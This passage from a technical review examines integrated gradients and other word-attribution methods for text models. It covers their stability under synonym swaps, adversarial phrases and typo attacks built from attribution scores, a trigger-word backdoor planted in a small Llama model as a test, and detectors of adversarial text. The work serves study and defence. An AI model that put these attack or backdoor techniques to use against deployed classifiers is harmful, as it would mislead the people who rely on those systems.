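IG's highest-scoring words changed less in the longer texts, however. On average, 3.45 of the top five stayed in the top five on SST-2 and 4.07 on IMDB, even though chance alone would produce less overlap in a longer text. One swap changes a smaller share of a long review, which usually has other words that support the same label. Even after three swaps, IG's correlation on IMDB was 0.87. The 100-word limit excludes most IMDB reviews, so the IMDB figures describe unusually short ones.

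### Ratings by four postgraduates

Four postgraduates rated how similar in meaning the edited texts were to the originals, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For the attack on IG with BERT on SST-2, the average was 2.75 after one swap, 2.47 after two and 2.21 after three. The last score is only a little above "medium", although Yang and colleagues present the ratings as evidence that the meaning stayed unchanged. They do acknowledge the decline and advise limiting the number of swaps. The results for one swap are therefore the most useful.

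Even those ratings are open to Morris and colleagues' objection to TextFooler's evaluation, because the students judged similarity, not whether the edit preserved the meaning. The paper doesn't report how many texts the students rated or how well they agreed. In its printed example, "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting," the attack disrupted IG by changing "fine" to "good", which is harmless, and "soccer action" to "soccer behavior", which a reviewer wouldn't write.

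The attack chooses swaps separately for each method, so the five methods explain different edited texts. This could bias the ranking if the attack damaged the meaning more for some methods than for others. After three swaps on SST-2, the meaning scores were 2.12 for texts aimed at the plain gradient and 2.23 for those aimed at LIME. After one swap the difference was 0.02, far too small to account for a gap of 0.32 in the correlations.

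A second test counted successful attacks on BERT with up to 20% of the words changed. An attack succeeded if either more than a set share of the ranks changed or the overlap in the top five fell below a set number. The order of the methods was the same at every threshold. But a 20% limit allows four swaps in a 20-word sentence, and the students never rated a sentence with that many.

### Changing the order, the synonyms and the number of steps

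To test whether the ranking depended on the details of the attack, Yang and colleagues put the words in random order. On SST-2 with BERT, IG's correlation after one swap rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Choosing an influential word thus accounts for roughly a third of the original drop from 1. The other methods also became steadier:

| Method | Ordered by masking | Random order | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
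| IG | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Attacking words in random order also tests whether the attack was unfair to leave-one-out by starting with that method's own top word. IG's lead over leave-one-out then shrinks from 0.07 to 0.04. Both versions of the attack still search for the most disruptive replacement, whereas Ivankay and colleagues randomised the replacements as well, so the experiment can't measure how much an arbitrary swap would disturb each method.

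The other variation used synonyms from WordNet instead of OpenHowNet. IG's correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.90, and the other methods' rose by 0.01 to 0.03. The order stayed essentially the same, but this is a weak test of the ranking because it used the BiLSTM on IMDB, where the five methods' correlations differed by at most 0.05 with OpenHowNet.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of steps in IG's sum between roughly 50 and 250. More steps made IG more stable, but the share of words whose rank changed fell by less than two percentage points. The two-word example min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows how using too few steps can exaggerate instability. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 raises the first word's exact score by 0.17, but its five-step score rises by 0.20, from 0.40 to 0.60, because the approximation error differs between the two texts. Extra steps remove this error and then have no further effect.

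The paper attributes IG's stability to a "more robust mechanism" and cites two of IG's axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. IG's axioms don't guarantee stability, so its averaging of gradients is a more plausible cause.

LIME's first place is harder to interpret because its explanations vary from run to run. The attack can pick a swap because LIME drew an unlucky sample on that run, which would make LIME look less stable than it is. Yang and colleagues don't report how much LIME varies without any edit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view of the two methods. It describes LIME as unstable under small changes and IG as partly stable, though its experiments used images, time series and tables instead of text.

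The way LIME fits its linear model may explain some of this disagreement. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, measured the largest change in attributions after a small change in the input, using numerical data designed to produce abrupt changes of slope. On a trained network, LIME scored 55.2 with ordinary linear regression but 2.8 with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. IG scored 17.9, which made it much more stable than LIME with ordinary regression but much less stable than LIME with lasso. Yang and colleagues don't state which form of regression they used.

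### A stable explanation can be wrong

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), defines an explanation's max-sensitivity as the largest distance its attributions can move when the input moves by at most r:

max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The best possible value is zero, and a constant explanation always achieves it. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about another stability measure. In a ranking like Yang and colleagues', a constant explanation would come first.

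To detect the problem, Yeh and colleagues use a second measure, infidelity. It checks whether the attributions predict how much the output falls when part of the input is removed:

infidelity = average of [I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is the part removed and Φ gives the predicted fall per unit. Take min(1, x₁ + x₂) again, with a constant explanation of 0.5 for each word. For the input (1, 1), the explanation correctly predicts that removing both words lowers the output by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the input (1, 0), it predicts that removing the first word lowers the output by 0.5, but the output falls by 1, giving a squared error of 0.25. IG predicts both falls exactly because its average slope for the first word changes from 0.5 to 1 between the two inputs. The two qualities can also improve together, as Yeh and colleagues found when they smoothed explanations moderately.

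Tests on language models show that the two rankings can differ. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained RoBERTa to handle masked words, then masked the highest-scoring words step by step and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking random words. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and IG 31.8, where zero means no better than random. This reverses their order in the stability ranking. The plain gradient multiplied by the embedding scored −3.7, so it did badly in both rankings. The test favours leave-one-out, which also works by masking words. On another dataset, bAbI-2, leave-one-out and IG were nearly equal (40.2 and 40.3).

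Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so they knew which word an explanation should identify. They then measured how much attribution each method gave that word. Removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000, LIME 0.367 and IG 0.040. Removing one word at a time works best when a single word decides the output, and it fails when either of two words is enough. In small hand-built networks that computed logical AND and OR, IG matched the expected attributions exactly and LIME did not. Finding one decisive word is about the simplest task an explanation method can face, however, so the trigger test is still serious evidence against IG.

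Some real explanations are close to the constant one. *ICE* (2026) evaluated attention and gradient scores on seven language models. In 18 of 56 English configurations, the scores identified important words worse than chance. Most of these cases involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence rather than to the words that mattered for the task. A synonym swap later in the sentence could leave such scores almost unchanged.

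In another example, from question answering, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated and paraphrased parts of GPT-2's prompts in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. Of the three methods they compared, scores based on removing parts of the prompt had the highest rank stability, at 0.81. In a representative case, the question received 0.92 of the total weight under this method, and the three context passages shared the other 0.08. The question's score isn't false, since the model needs the question to answer it, but a reader can learn little from it about which passage the answer came from.

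## Using word importance to change a model's answer

A method can produce steady maps and still point to the wrong words. An attacker trying to change a model's answer will notice such errors, because editing words the model ignores has little effect. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used IG scores to design attacks on three question-answering systems. For a system that answers questions about images, IG gave high scores to generic words such as "what" and "many". Adding phrases made of these words before each question cut the system's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, while phrases made of low-scoring words cut it only to 46.9%. This gap suggests that the scores are related to what the model relied on.

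Two of the four researchers, Taly and Sundararajan, had introduced IG a year earlier. The team's attacks add phrases, replace nouns or delete words, so they are cruder than misspellings and synonym swaps. TextFooler ranks a text's words and then searches for replacements, whereas Mudrakarta and colleagues looked at the scores across many questions, wrote a few phrases by hand and added the same phrase to every question. The damage therefore can't come from a search that tries dozens of edits on each text.

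### Phrases that change answers about images

The visual system encodes a question with an LSTM, combines it with the image and picks one of 3,000 common answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same image with an empty question made of padding as the IG baseline, so the attributions measure only the question's contribution. They left out questions whose answer matched the baseline's, because attributions are uninformative when the two predictions are the same.

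One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the model correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The answer was still "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. These edits suggest that the low score for "symmetrical" was accurate, even though a person would consider the word essential to the question.

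The main attack put a phrase before every question:

| Phrase | Number of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| Three attack phrases combined | – | 19.0% |
| "tell me" | 2 | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 2 | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | 4 | 49.8% |
| Three control phrases combined | – | 46.9% |

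The combined rows presumably count a question as correct only if the model gets it right with all three phrases. No single phrase brings accuracy down to 19%, so an attacker would have to know which phrase to use for each question to get that result. The attack phrases lower accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points individually and 42 combined, compared with 9 and 14 for the controls, so their effect is about three times as large either way.

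"In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first, an attack phrase, lowers accuracy by 17 points more than the second, a control. Length therefore doesn't explain that gap, although the attack phrases are longer on average and extra words could confuse the model whatever their scores. The choice of phrases is a weaker point, because Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote them by hand, don't report how many they tried, and describe the controls as examples of phrases that did little harm. Drawing the attack phrases at random from high-scoring generic words and the controls from low-scoring ones would have ruled out a favourable selection.

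### How much of the question the model needs

In a second set of tests, Mudrakarta and colleagues measured what they call overstability, a model's tendency to keep its answer after an edit that should change it. This differs from the stability of a saliency map, which concerns attributions rather than answers. They counted how often each word was among the top-scoring words in a question, then deleted all but the most frequent of these from every question. When "color" was the only word left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy.

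That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy when the questions were empty. It scored about 27% with no question, and half of its original accuracy is about 31%. The word "color" therefore adds at least three and a half points, and the image and the most common answers account for the rest. Mudrakarta and colleagues also didn't test keeping a different common word, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model behaves than of how well IG ranks words.

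When a phrase attack puts "what is the answer to" before a complete question, accuracy falls to 31.7%, not far above the 27% the model reaches with no question. The five added words have no content of their own, but they cancel most of the accuracy the model gained from reading the question.

In another test, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently received low attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". On average over ten replacement words, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It would have given some of these answers with no question at all. A test of IG would also need a matching figure for replacing a high-scoring word, and there is none. Still, the result fits the low scores the researchers saw on many nouns, and it is strong evidence that the model's answers often didn't depend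 on what a question was about.

### Questions about tables

The second system, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns a question into a short program of four steps, each with an operation and a table column, and runs the program on the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG to find which words trigger which operation. Some links made sense, such as "least" triggering the operation that finds a minimum, but others did not, such as "not", which tended to trigger "next", "last" and "min".

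Phrases containing such misplaced triggers sharply lowered Neural Programmer's accuracy, which was 33.5% on normal questions. Adding "in not a lot of words" before the question lowered it to 20.6%, and adding the phrase after the question lowered it to 10.0%. Four attack phrases combined reduced accuracy to 3.3%, while two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", reduced it to 27.1%. Comparing four phrases with two favours the attack, but the first two attack phrases alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

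The researchers also used the scores to find edits that add no words. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting all such function words from the questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%. In "which nation earned the most gold medals?", "gold" triggered the operation "first", which gives the right answer only if the table lists the winner first. On a set of tables altered to penalise reliance on row order, accuracy fell to 23%. Here the researchers used IG to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answers, then tested it by changing the tables rather than the words that IG had scored.

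### Sentences that mislead a reading model

The third system finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Other researchers had already attacked such systems by adding a sentence that resembles an answer but doesn't change the correct one. Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG to explain when this attack works. Of 1,000 attacks on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, 508 fooled it. The attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, and 40% of the time when it didn't.

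The two rates and the overall total imply groups of about 400 and 600 attacks, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the comparison shows only a correlation. A sentence that keeps the question's important words probably keeps more of its words in general, and that closer resemblance to the question may be what misleads the model. Comparing added sentences that repeat the same number of question words, with high-scoring words in one group and low-scoring words in the other, would separate the two explanations.

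Mudrakarta and colleagues also repaired some failed attacks by hand. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" didn't fool the model, but replacing "Bracco" with "Melfi" did. This is a clean test because only one word changed. In three of the five printed repairs, the researchers also moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph, so the restored word may not fully explain why those attacks succeeded.

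### The same phrases on another dataset

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the phrase attack on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people with their questions about them. Halbe computed IG scores for one model on an ordinary set of image questions and used the phrases against two other models. These were Pythia, the winner of the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and a model with the same design as the visual system attacked in 2018.

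The phrases still lowered accuracy, but the gap between attack and control shrank sharply. The attack phrase "in not many words" lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53% to 42.3%, while the control phrase "answer this for me" lowered it to 46.3%. The same phrases lowered the accuracy of the model of the original design from 48.8% to 44.5% and 45.9%. The gap between these two four-word phrases was 17 points in 2018, compared with 4 points for Pythia and 1.4 points for the model of the original design.

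This is partly because "this" was among the high-scoring words in Halbe's analysis, so "answer this for me" no longer works as a low-attribution control. Accuracy on VizWiz also has less room to fall, because many of its questions have no answer and Pythia labelled 58% of all questions unanswerable before any attack. Adding "in not many words" to the start of the questions raised that share to 91%, and "unanswerable" is often the correct answer. Halbe's strongest combination of phrases reduced Pythia's accuracy to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it scored with empty questions.

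Halbe's examples suggest how the phrases work. When "in not many words" preceded "what is the color of this fruit?", the model answered "1". Halbe attributes this to "many", a word that normally signals a counting question and here apparently overrode the rest of the sentence. The overstability did not recur, however. When Halbe replaced words so that a question's meaning changed, the model mostly answered "unanswerable".

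### Choosing words with small Polish models

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, June 2025) brought the approach closer to misspelling attacks and compared IG with other methods. To test large language models in Polish without the heavy computation of attributions for them, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained three small BERT-type classifiers as proxies. They used the proxies' attributions to choose words, then damaged those words in up to ten places per text.

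The texts came from five test sets covering unfair contract clauses, cyberbullying, shop reviews and two collections of other reviews. There were ten kinds of edit:

- Seven change characters: slips to a neighbouring key, scanning errors such as "sła6a" for "słaba" (poor), missing accents, and random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of letters.
- Three work on whole words: inserting a space, making a typical Polish spelling mistake, and replacing the word with a related one from the Polish counterpart of WordNet.

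Character edits changed at most four letters in a word. An attack counted as a success if it made the model mislabel a text it had classified correctly. The program made each edit at random instead of searching for the most damaging one, so the methods differ mainly in which words they change.

The table shows success rates on the proxies, averaged over the kinds of edit and the number of damaged words. The last column is an unweighted average over the 14 combinations of proxy and test set. One proxy, HerBERT, failed to learn the cyberbullying task, so this combination is missing.

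| Method | PolBERT, shop reviews | HerBERT, shop reviews | RoBERTa, shop reviews | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 22% | 14% | 25% | 10.8% |
| Attention gradient rollout | 28% | 11% | 21% | 10.6% |
| IG | 20% | 10% | 21% | 8.9% |
| Attention rollout | 16% | 9% | 14% | 7.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 12% | 8% | 10% | 6.1% |
| Plain gradient | 12% | 8% | 10% | 6.0% |

The two rollout methods trace attention weights through the network's layers, and one of them also uses gradients. IG came third overall. It beat the plain gradient in 10 of the 14 combinations and tied with it after rounding in the other four.

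Chrabąszcz and colleagues show the results for randomly chosen words only in a chart, without numbers, but they observe that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did about as well as random choice. If those two methods' results stand in for the random baseline, choosing words with IG raised the success rate by roughly half. SHAP's lead is not very surprising, because SHAP measures how the output changes when words are hidden, and a badly damaged word is nearly a hidden one.

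A single edit rarely worked, which the averages don't show. With one keyboard slip, the attack on RoBERTa succeeded in 4.5% of the texts when IG was used to choose the word and 2.9% when the plain gradient was used. With ten damaged words, the rates were 21.9% and 13.5%. For missing accents, the rates were almost identical, at 3.7% and 3.6%, probably because many words have no accent to remove and the edit seldom stops the model from recognizing a word.

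### From proxies to large models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues attacked the large models using only the words that SHAP chose on the RoBERTa proxy, so the results for these models are not evidence about IG. They tested Bielik, a model built for Polish, along with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small by the standards of 2026. On the cyberbullying messages, keyboard typos changed 45% of Bielik's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 35% of Mistral's and 15% of Llama's.

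The experiments on the large models include no test that damages random words in the same texts, so they don't show how much the proxy's ranking added. Some of the high rates probably reflect guessing. Llama classified only 45% of the contract clauses correctly, although there were just two classes. Missing accents overturned 22% of its correct answers on these clauses, compared with 4% for the RoBERTa proxy, and the most damaging edit overturned 34%. The mildest edit did about two thirds as much damage as the strongest, so Llama's answers were probably unstable to begin with.

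Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, compared targeted typos with random ones. They used plain gradients to pick influential words in reasoning questions and added typos to those words. Four targeted typos lowered Mistral 7B's average accuracy by 11.9 points, while four random typos lowered it by 2.6. An attack prepared on a small model can also work on a larger one. The questions altered for Mistral lowered Vicuna 33B's accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos.

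The choice of words accounts for only part of that advantage. At each step, Gan and colleagues generated a batch of candidate typos and kept the one that most raised the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The random version skipped this selection. Choosing words at random but still keeping the best typo from each batch would have shown how much the gradients contributed.

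### What a successful attack implies about the scores

Mudrakarta and colleagues present their attacks as "empirical validation of attributions", and their reasoning is sound within limits. IG indicated that "many" and "not" mattered more to the model than the nouns, which a person reading the questions would not have guessed. The researchers used this finding to write new questions, and the model failed on them much more often than on the controls. The Polish results are similar, though the task and kind of network were different. IG therefore tracks something that the model uses, at least on average.

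An attack can beat random word choice on average even when the importance scores it uses are wrong for most texts. Suppose each text has 20 words, and damaging either of two of them would flip the label. Picking one word at random succeeds 10% of the time. A method whose top word is one of those two in 30% of the texts would triple the success rate, even though its top word is wrong in the other 70%. That method would be very useful to someone who wants to break the model, but poor for a doctor who wants to know why the model gave one patient a particular label.

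An attack can succeed without ranking words by importance. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the permitted replacements fixed and changed only the order in which the attack went through the words. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from WordNet, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time with words ordered by plain gradient and 53.9% with words in random order. The attack could continue through the whole review, so a bad order mainly meant more queries to the model (118 on average for random order and 94 for gradient order). In one test on another task, random order succeeded 82.6% of the time and gradient order 68.4%. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a ranking identifies the important words, unless the attack may edit only a few words and is compared with a random-order attack under the same limit.

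Yin and colleagues built such a comparison into a direct test of faithfulness. They added noise only to the embeddings of a text's top-scoring words and measured the least noise needed to flip the label, with less noise indicating a better choice of words. For BERT on SST-2, the result was 0.853 with random words, 0.711 with IG and 0.546 with the plain gradient, so IG improved on random choice by only about half as much as the plain gradient did. When they removed the top words instead, IG did somewhat better than the plain gradient, and both beat random choice. The noise test favours the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

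### Planted words with a known importance

None of these experiments shows which words a model relied on in a given text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by inserting artificial tokens into some of the training texts and setting the labels to match, so that one token always meant a positive review, for example. The trained models were almost perfect on new texts with inserted tokens, while models that had never seen the tokens in training scored 50%. An accurate explanation should therefore rank the inserted token first. The table shows how often IG did so when a single token decided the label.

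| Network | Baseline | Output explained | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Padding | Probability | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Padding | Probability | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| BERT | Padding | Class output before scaling | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| BERT | Mask token | Class output before scaling | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Zero vectors | Class output before scaling | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The first row resembles the 2018 set-up, in which Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG with a padding baseline to explain the probabilities of an LSTM-based system. IG worked well in that row, which helps explain why their attacks succeeded. With the same settings on BERT, IG missed the decisive word in about four out of five IMDB reviews. When the order of two tokens decided the label, its precision fell as low as 0.10. The success of the 2018 attacks therefore doesn't show that IG maps of later models are reliable.

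Better settings helped, but no baseline was best in every case. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. In all nine tests on BERT, IG with the zero baseline did exactly as well as the plain gradient multiplied by the embedding. Averaging the slopes along the path seems to have made IG's maps steadier in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but here it made them no better at finding the decisive word.

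The plain gradient reached a precision of 0.87 or higher on BERT when Bastings and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient vector. Scoring each token by the mean of the vector's numbers lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Such cancellation may explain why the plain gradient did no better than chance in the Polish study, which doesn't specify how it turned gradient vectors into scores.

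One response to the baseline problem is to train the model to handle missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on texts with masked words, so it learned to represent "no information at this position". A baseline made of masks then resembles inputs the model saw in training, unlike a row of zero vectors in BERT.

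### Limits on what the scores can guarantee

A mathematical result supports a cautious reading of the attacks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear methods, such as IG, can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem applies to fairly flexible classes of models, including neural networks, but it doesn't rule out IG performing well on a particular visual system or a set of Polish reviews.

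Bilodeau and colleagues add that once a user has a concrete question, running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. The phrase attacks combine the two approaches. IG narrowed thousands of words down to a few candidates, and running the model on new questions confirmed that IG had picked the right ones. These runs would also have revealed if it had picked the wrong ones.

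*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) also uses IG to propose words for further tests, in this case words that may make a language model respond defensively. The method divides each word's IG score by how common the word is in English, so a word 100 times as common needs a score 100 times as high to rank equally. This brings out topical words, but it would have hidden the main discovery of 2018, that a model relied on some of the most common words in the language.

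IG may not be the best source of such proposals for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. An existing test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps twice as many tokens as one whose scores average 0.3, and it can look more faithful just because more of the text is left. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. With this correction, no method was consistently the best at choosing tokens that preserved the model's output.

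## Using integrated gradients to detect adversarial text

IG scores can help a defender find altered words as well as help an attacker choose which words to alter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Moraliyage, Kulawardana and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called Explainability-Guided Vote (EGV). EGV replaces the words that have the strongest IG scores with synonyms, classifies the new versions, and flags the text if their vote disagrees with the original label. It had a higher detection F1 score than a similar method that replaces randomly chosen words in 24 of 27 comparisons. On film reviews, however, much of that lead seems to come from flagging more texts in general, including clean ones.

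### How the vote works

EGV works as follows:

1. Classify the text and compute the IG scores for the predicted label.
2. Select the k words with the greatest positive and negative influence on that label.
3. Produce k variants of the text by replacing these words with synonyms.
4. Classify the variants and flag the text if the vote goes to a different label.

The description CDAC-lab published with the code uses k for both the number of words and the number of variants. The method does not change the classifier or its training.

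Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a moving film with fine acting" as positive, and an attacker flips the label to negative by changing "moving" to "poignant". In this invented case, the IG scores for the negative label are 0.6 for "poignant", −0.3 for "fine", −0.1 for "acting" and 0.05 for "film". With k = 3, EGV replaces the first three words and might get these results:

| Variant | Label |
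|---|---|
| a touching film with good performances | Positive |
| a stirring film with great performances | Positive |
| a sad film with decent performances | Negative |

The vote is two to one for positive, but the original label was negative, so EGV flags the text. The third variant keeps the wrong label because "sad" is a poor synonym for "poignant". Poor synonyms can also cause false alarms. If EGV replaced "moving" with "shifting" in the clean sentence, the label might flip even though nobody had tampered with the text.

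### Detection rates and false alarms

Moraliyage and colleagues tested EGV with a CNN, a BiLSTM and BERT on IMDB, SST-2 and AG News. They used the synonym attacks PWWS and TextFooler, along with BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

They compared EGV with two earlier detectors. One also replaces words with synonyms and takes a vote, but it picks the words at random, so it is an approximate random control for the IG ranking. The other comes from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2021), which found that attackers' replacements differ in frequency from the words they replace. This detector swaps rare words for more common synonyms.

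The table shows the results for BERT as F1 scores, with accuracy in brackets. F1 combines the share of attacked texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Dataset | Attack | EGV | Random words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 0.86 (85.2%) | 0.84 (86.2%) | 0.86 (90.0%) |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.90 (88.8%) | 0.90 (90.6%) | 0.82 (87.5%) |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.68 (73.2%) | 0.65 (73.6%) | 0.57 (73.7%) |
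| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.63 (64.5%) | 0.50 (65.5%) | 0.83 (84.5%) |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.67 (67.5%) | 0.58 (69.4%) | 0.70 (75.9%) |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.59 (61.9%) | 0.33 (58.4%) | 0.41 (59.9%) |
| AG News | PWWS | 0.87 (84.4%) | 0.80 (83.0%) | 0.87 (88.4%) |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.89 (87.6%) | 0.80 (83.0%) | 0.78 (82.5%) |
| AG News | BAE | 0.67 (65.0%) | 0.58 (68.5%) | 0.24 (51.2%) |

EGV mostly beat the baselines on F1, but across all three classifiers it was less accurate than the random vote in 17 of the 27 comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, EGV did better on both detection accuracy and F1. Its clearest gains were on AG News under TextFooler, where it led on both measures with every classifier, by 5 to 10 percentage points in accuracy.

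A detector can have a higher F1 at the same accuracy only by raising more alarms, both correct and false. Write TP for the attacked texts it catches, FN for those it misses, and FP for false alarms. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Equal accuracy on the same texts means the same total number of errors, FP + FN. F1 can then be higher only if TP is higher, which means FN is lower and FP is higher by the same amount.

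If half of the test texts were attacked, F1 and accuracy together determine both rates. For PWWS attacks on BERT with SST-2, they imply roughly the following:

| Detector | Attacked texts caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EGV | 60% | 31% |
| Random words | 35% | 4% |
| Rare words | 76% | 7% |

A false-alarm rate of 31% would make EGV hard to use on sentences like these. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacked, EGV would catch 60 of them and raise about 3,070 false alarms. F1 also makes weak detectors look better than they are. On a half-attacked test set, a rule that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.67, as high as EGV's best result for BERT on SST-2 under the three word-swap attacks.

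These estimates are rough because some published figures don't fit a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. For DeepWordBug on IMDB with BERT, EGV has a published accuracy of 91.5% and an F1 of 0.94, but on such a test set, that accuracy allows an F1 of at most 0.92. Either some test sets contained more attacked texts than clean ones, or the accuracy column measures something else, such as how often the classifier's label is right after the vote corrects it.

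SST-2's short sentences probably make the vote less reliable, because there are fewer other words to outweigh a single bad synonym. Against DeepWordBug, EGV's F1 ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across the datasets and classifiers, but the results don't include figures for the two earlier detectors.

### A detector trained on Shapley values

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise explanations of attacked texts. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) attacked a BiLSTM with PWWS and used an approximation designed for neural networks to compute Shapley values for each clean and attacked text. They then trained simple classifiers, such as a random forest, to distinguish the two groups of explanations.

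With the best classifier for each dataset, the F1 score was 0.96 on IMDB, 0.77 on SST-2 and 0.91 on AG News. EGV scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.91 against the same attack on the same type of network. The two detectors were not tested on the same texts, but the set-ups seem fairly similar, since the frequency-based detector scored 0.77 on IMDB and 0.63 on SST-2 in the figures Huber and colleagues cite, and 0.78 and 0.61 in the EGV paper.

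The Shapley detector had the advantage of being trained on the same attack it was tested on. It needed roughly 3,000 to 4,000 examples before its performance levelled off, and it transferred poorly to other data. Its F1 fell to 0.56 when Huber and colleagues trained it on IMDB and tested it on SST-2, and to 0.42 when they did the reverse. Training on Yelp reviews gave an F1 of 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2, which is little or no better than flagging everything. EGV doesn't have to learn what an attack looks like, so a user can apply it to a new classifier without first generating thousands of attacks.

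The Shapley detector relies on patterns across the whole explanation, whereas EGV uses the scores only to decide which words to replace. On AG News, for example, a two-dimensional plot of the Shapley values showed four clusters of clean texts, one for each topic, and a fifth cluster containing most of the attacked texts.

### Why an unstable map can still help

A few word swaps can change an IG map almost completely, as Ivankay et al. and others found, but EGV can still use IG for detection because it doesn't compare the maps of two texts. It computes one map of the text it receives and replaces the words with the strongest scores. If an attacker changed three words in a 100-word review and all three are among the ten that EGV selects, the ranking of the other 97 matters little. EGV may not need to select all three, because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, and undoing one swap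 may be enough to flip it back.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested directly whether importance scores find the edited words, using the plain gradient instead of IG. On Yelp reviews classified by RoBERTa, when an attack had changed one to six words, the 20 highest-scoring words included more than 80% of the changed words. This held for two word-swap attacks and for DeepWordBug.

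Attacked texts may also be fragile throughout, in which case a detector can succeed without finding the edits. Tuck and Verma masked 20 words in each text, one at a time, and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. It moved 1.93 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones when they used the gradient to pick the words, and 1.88 times as far when they picked words at random. Random picks will include some of the edited words, especially in short news items, but the ratios are still close.

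The ranking made more difference to detection itself. Tuck and Verma trained a small network on the importance scores and the movements. Against TextFooler on the Yelp reviews, it was 89.9% accurate with gradient-ranked words and 77.4% with random ones. For the two word-swap attacks, methods that ranked the edited words higher also tended to detect more attacks, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.66. For DeepWordBug the correlation was −0.10, so detection did not seem to depend on finding the misspelled words. EGV's good results against DeepWordBug are therefore weak evidence that IG located the misspellings. A thesaurus has no entry for "moive", so a synonym vote that doesn't first correct the spelling can only change the surrounding words.

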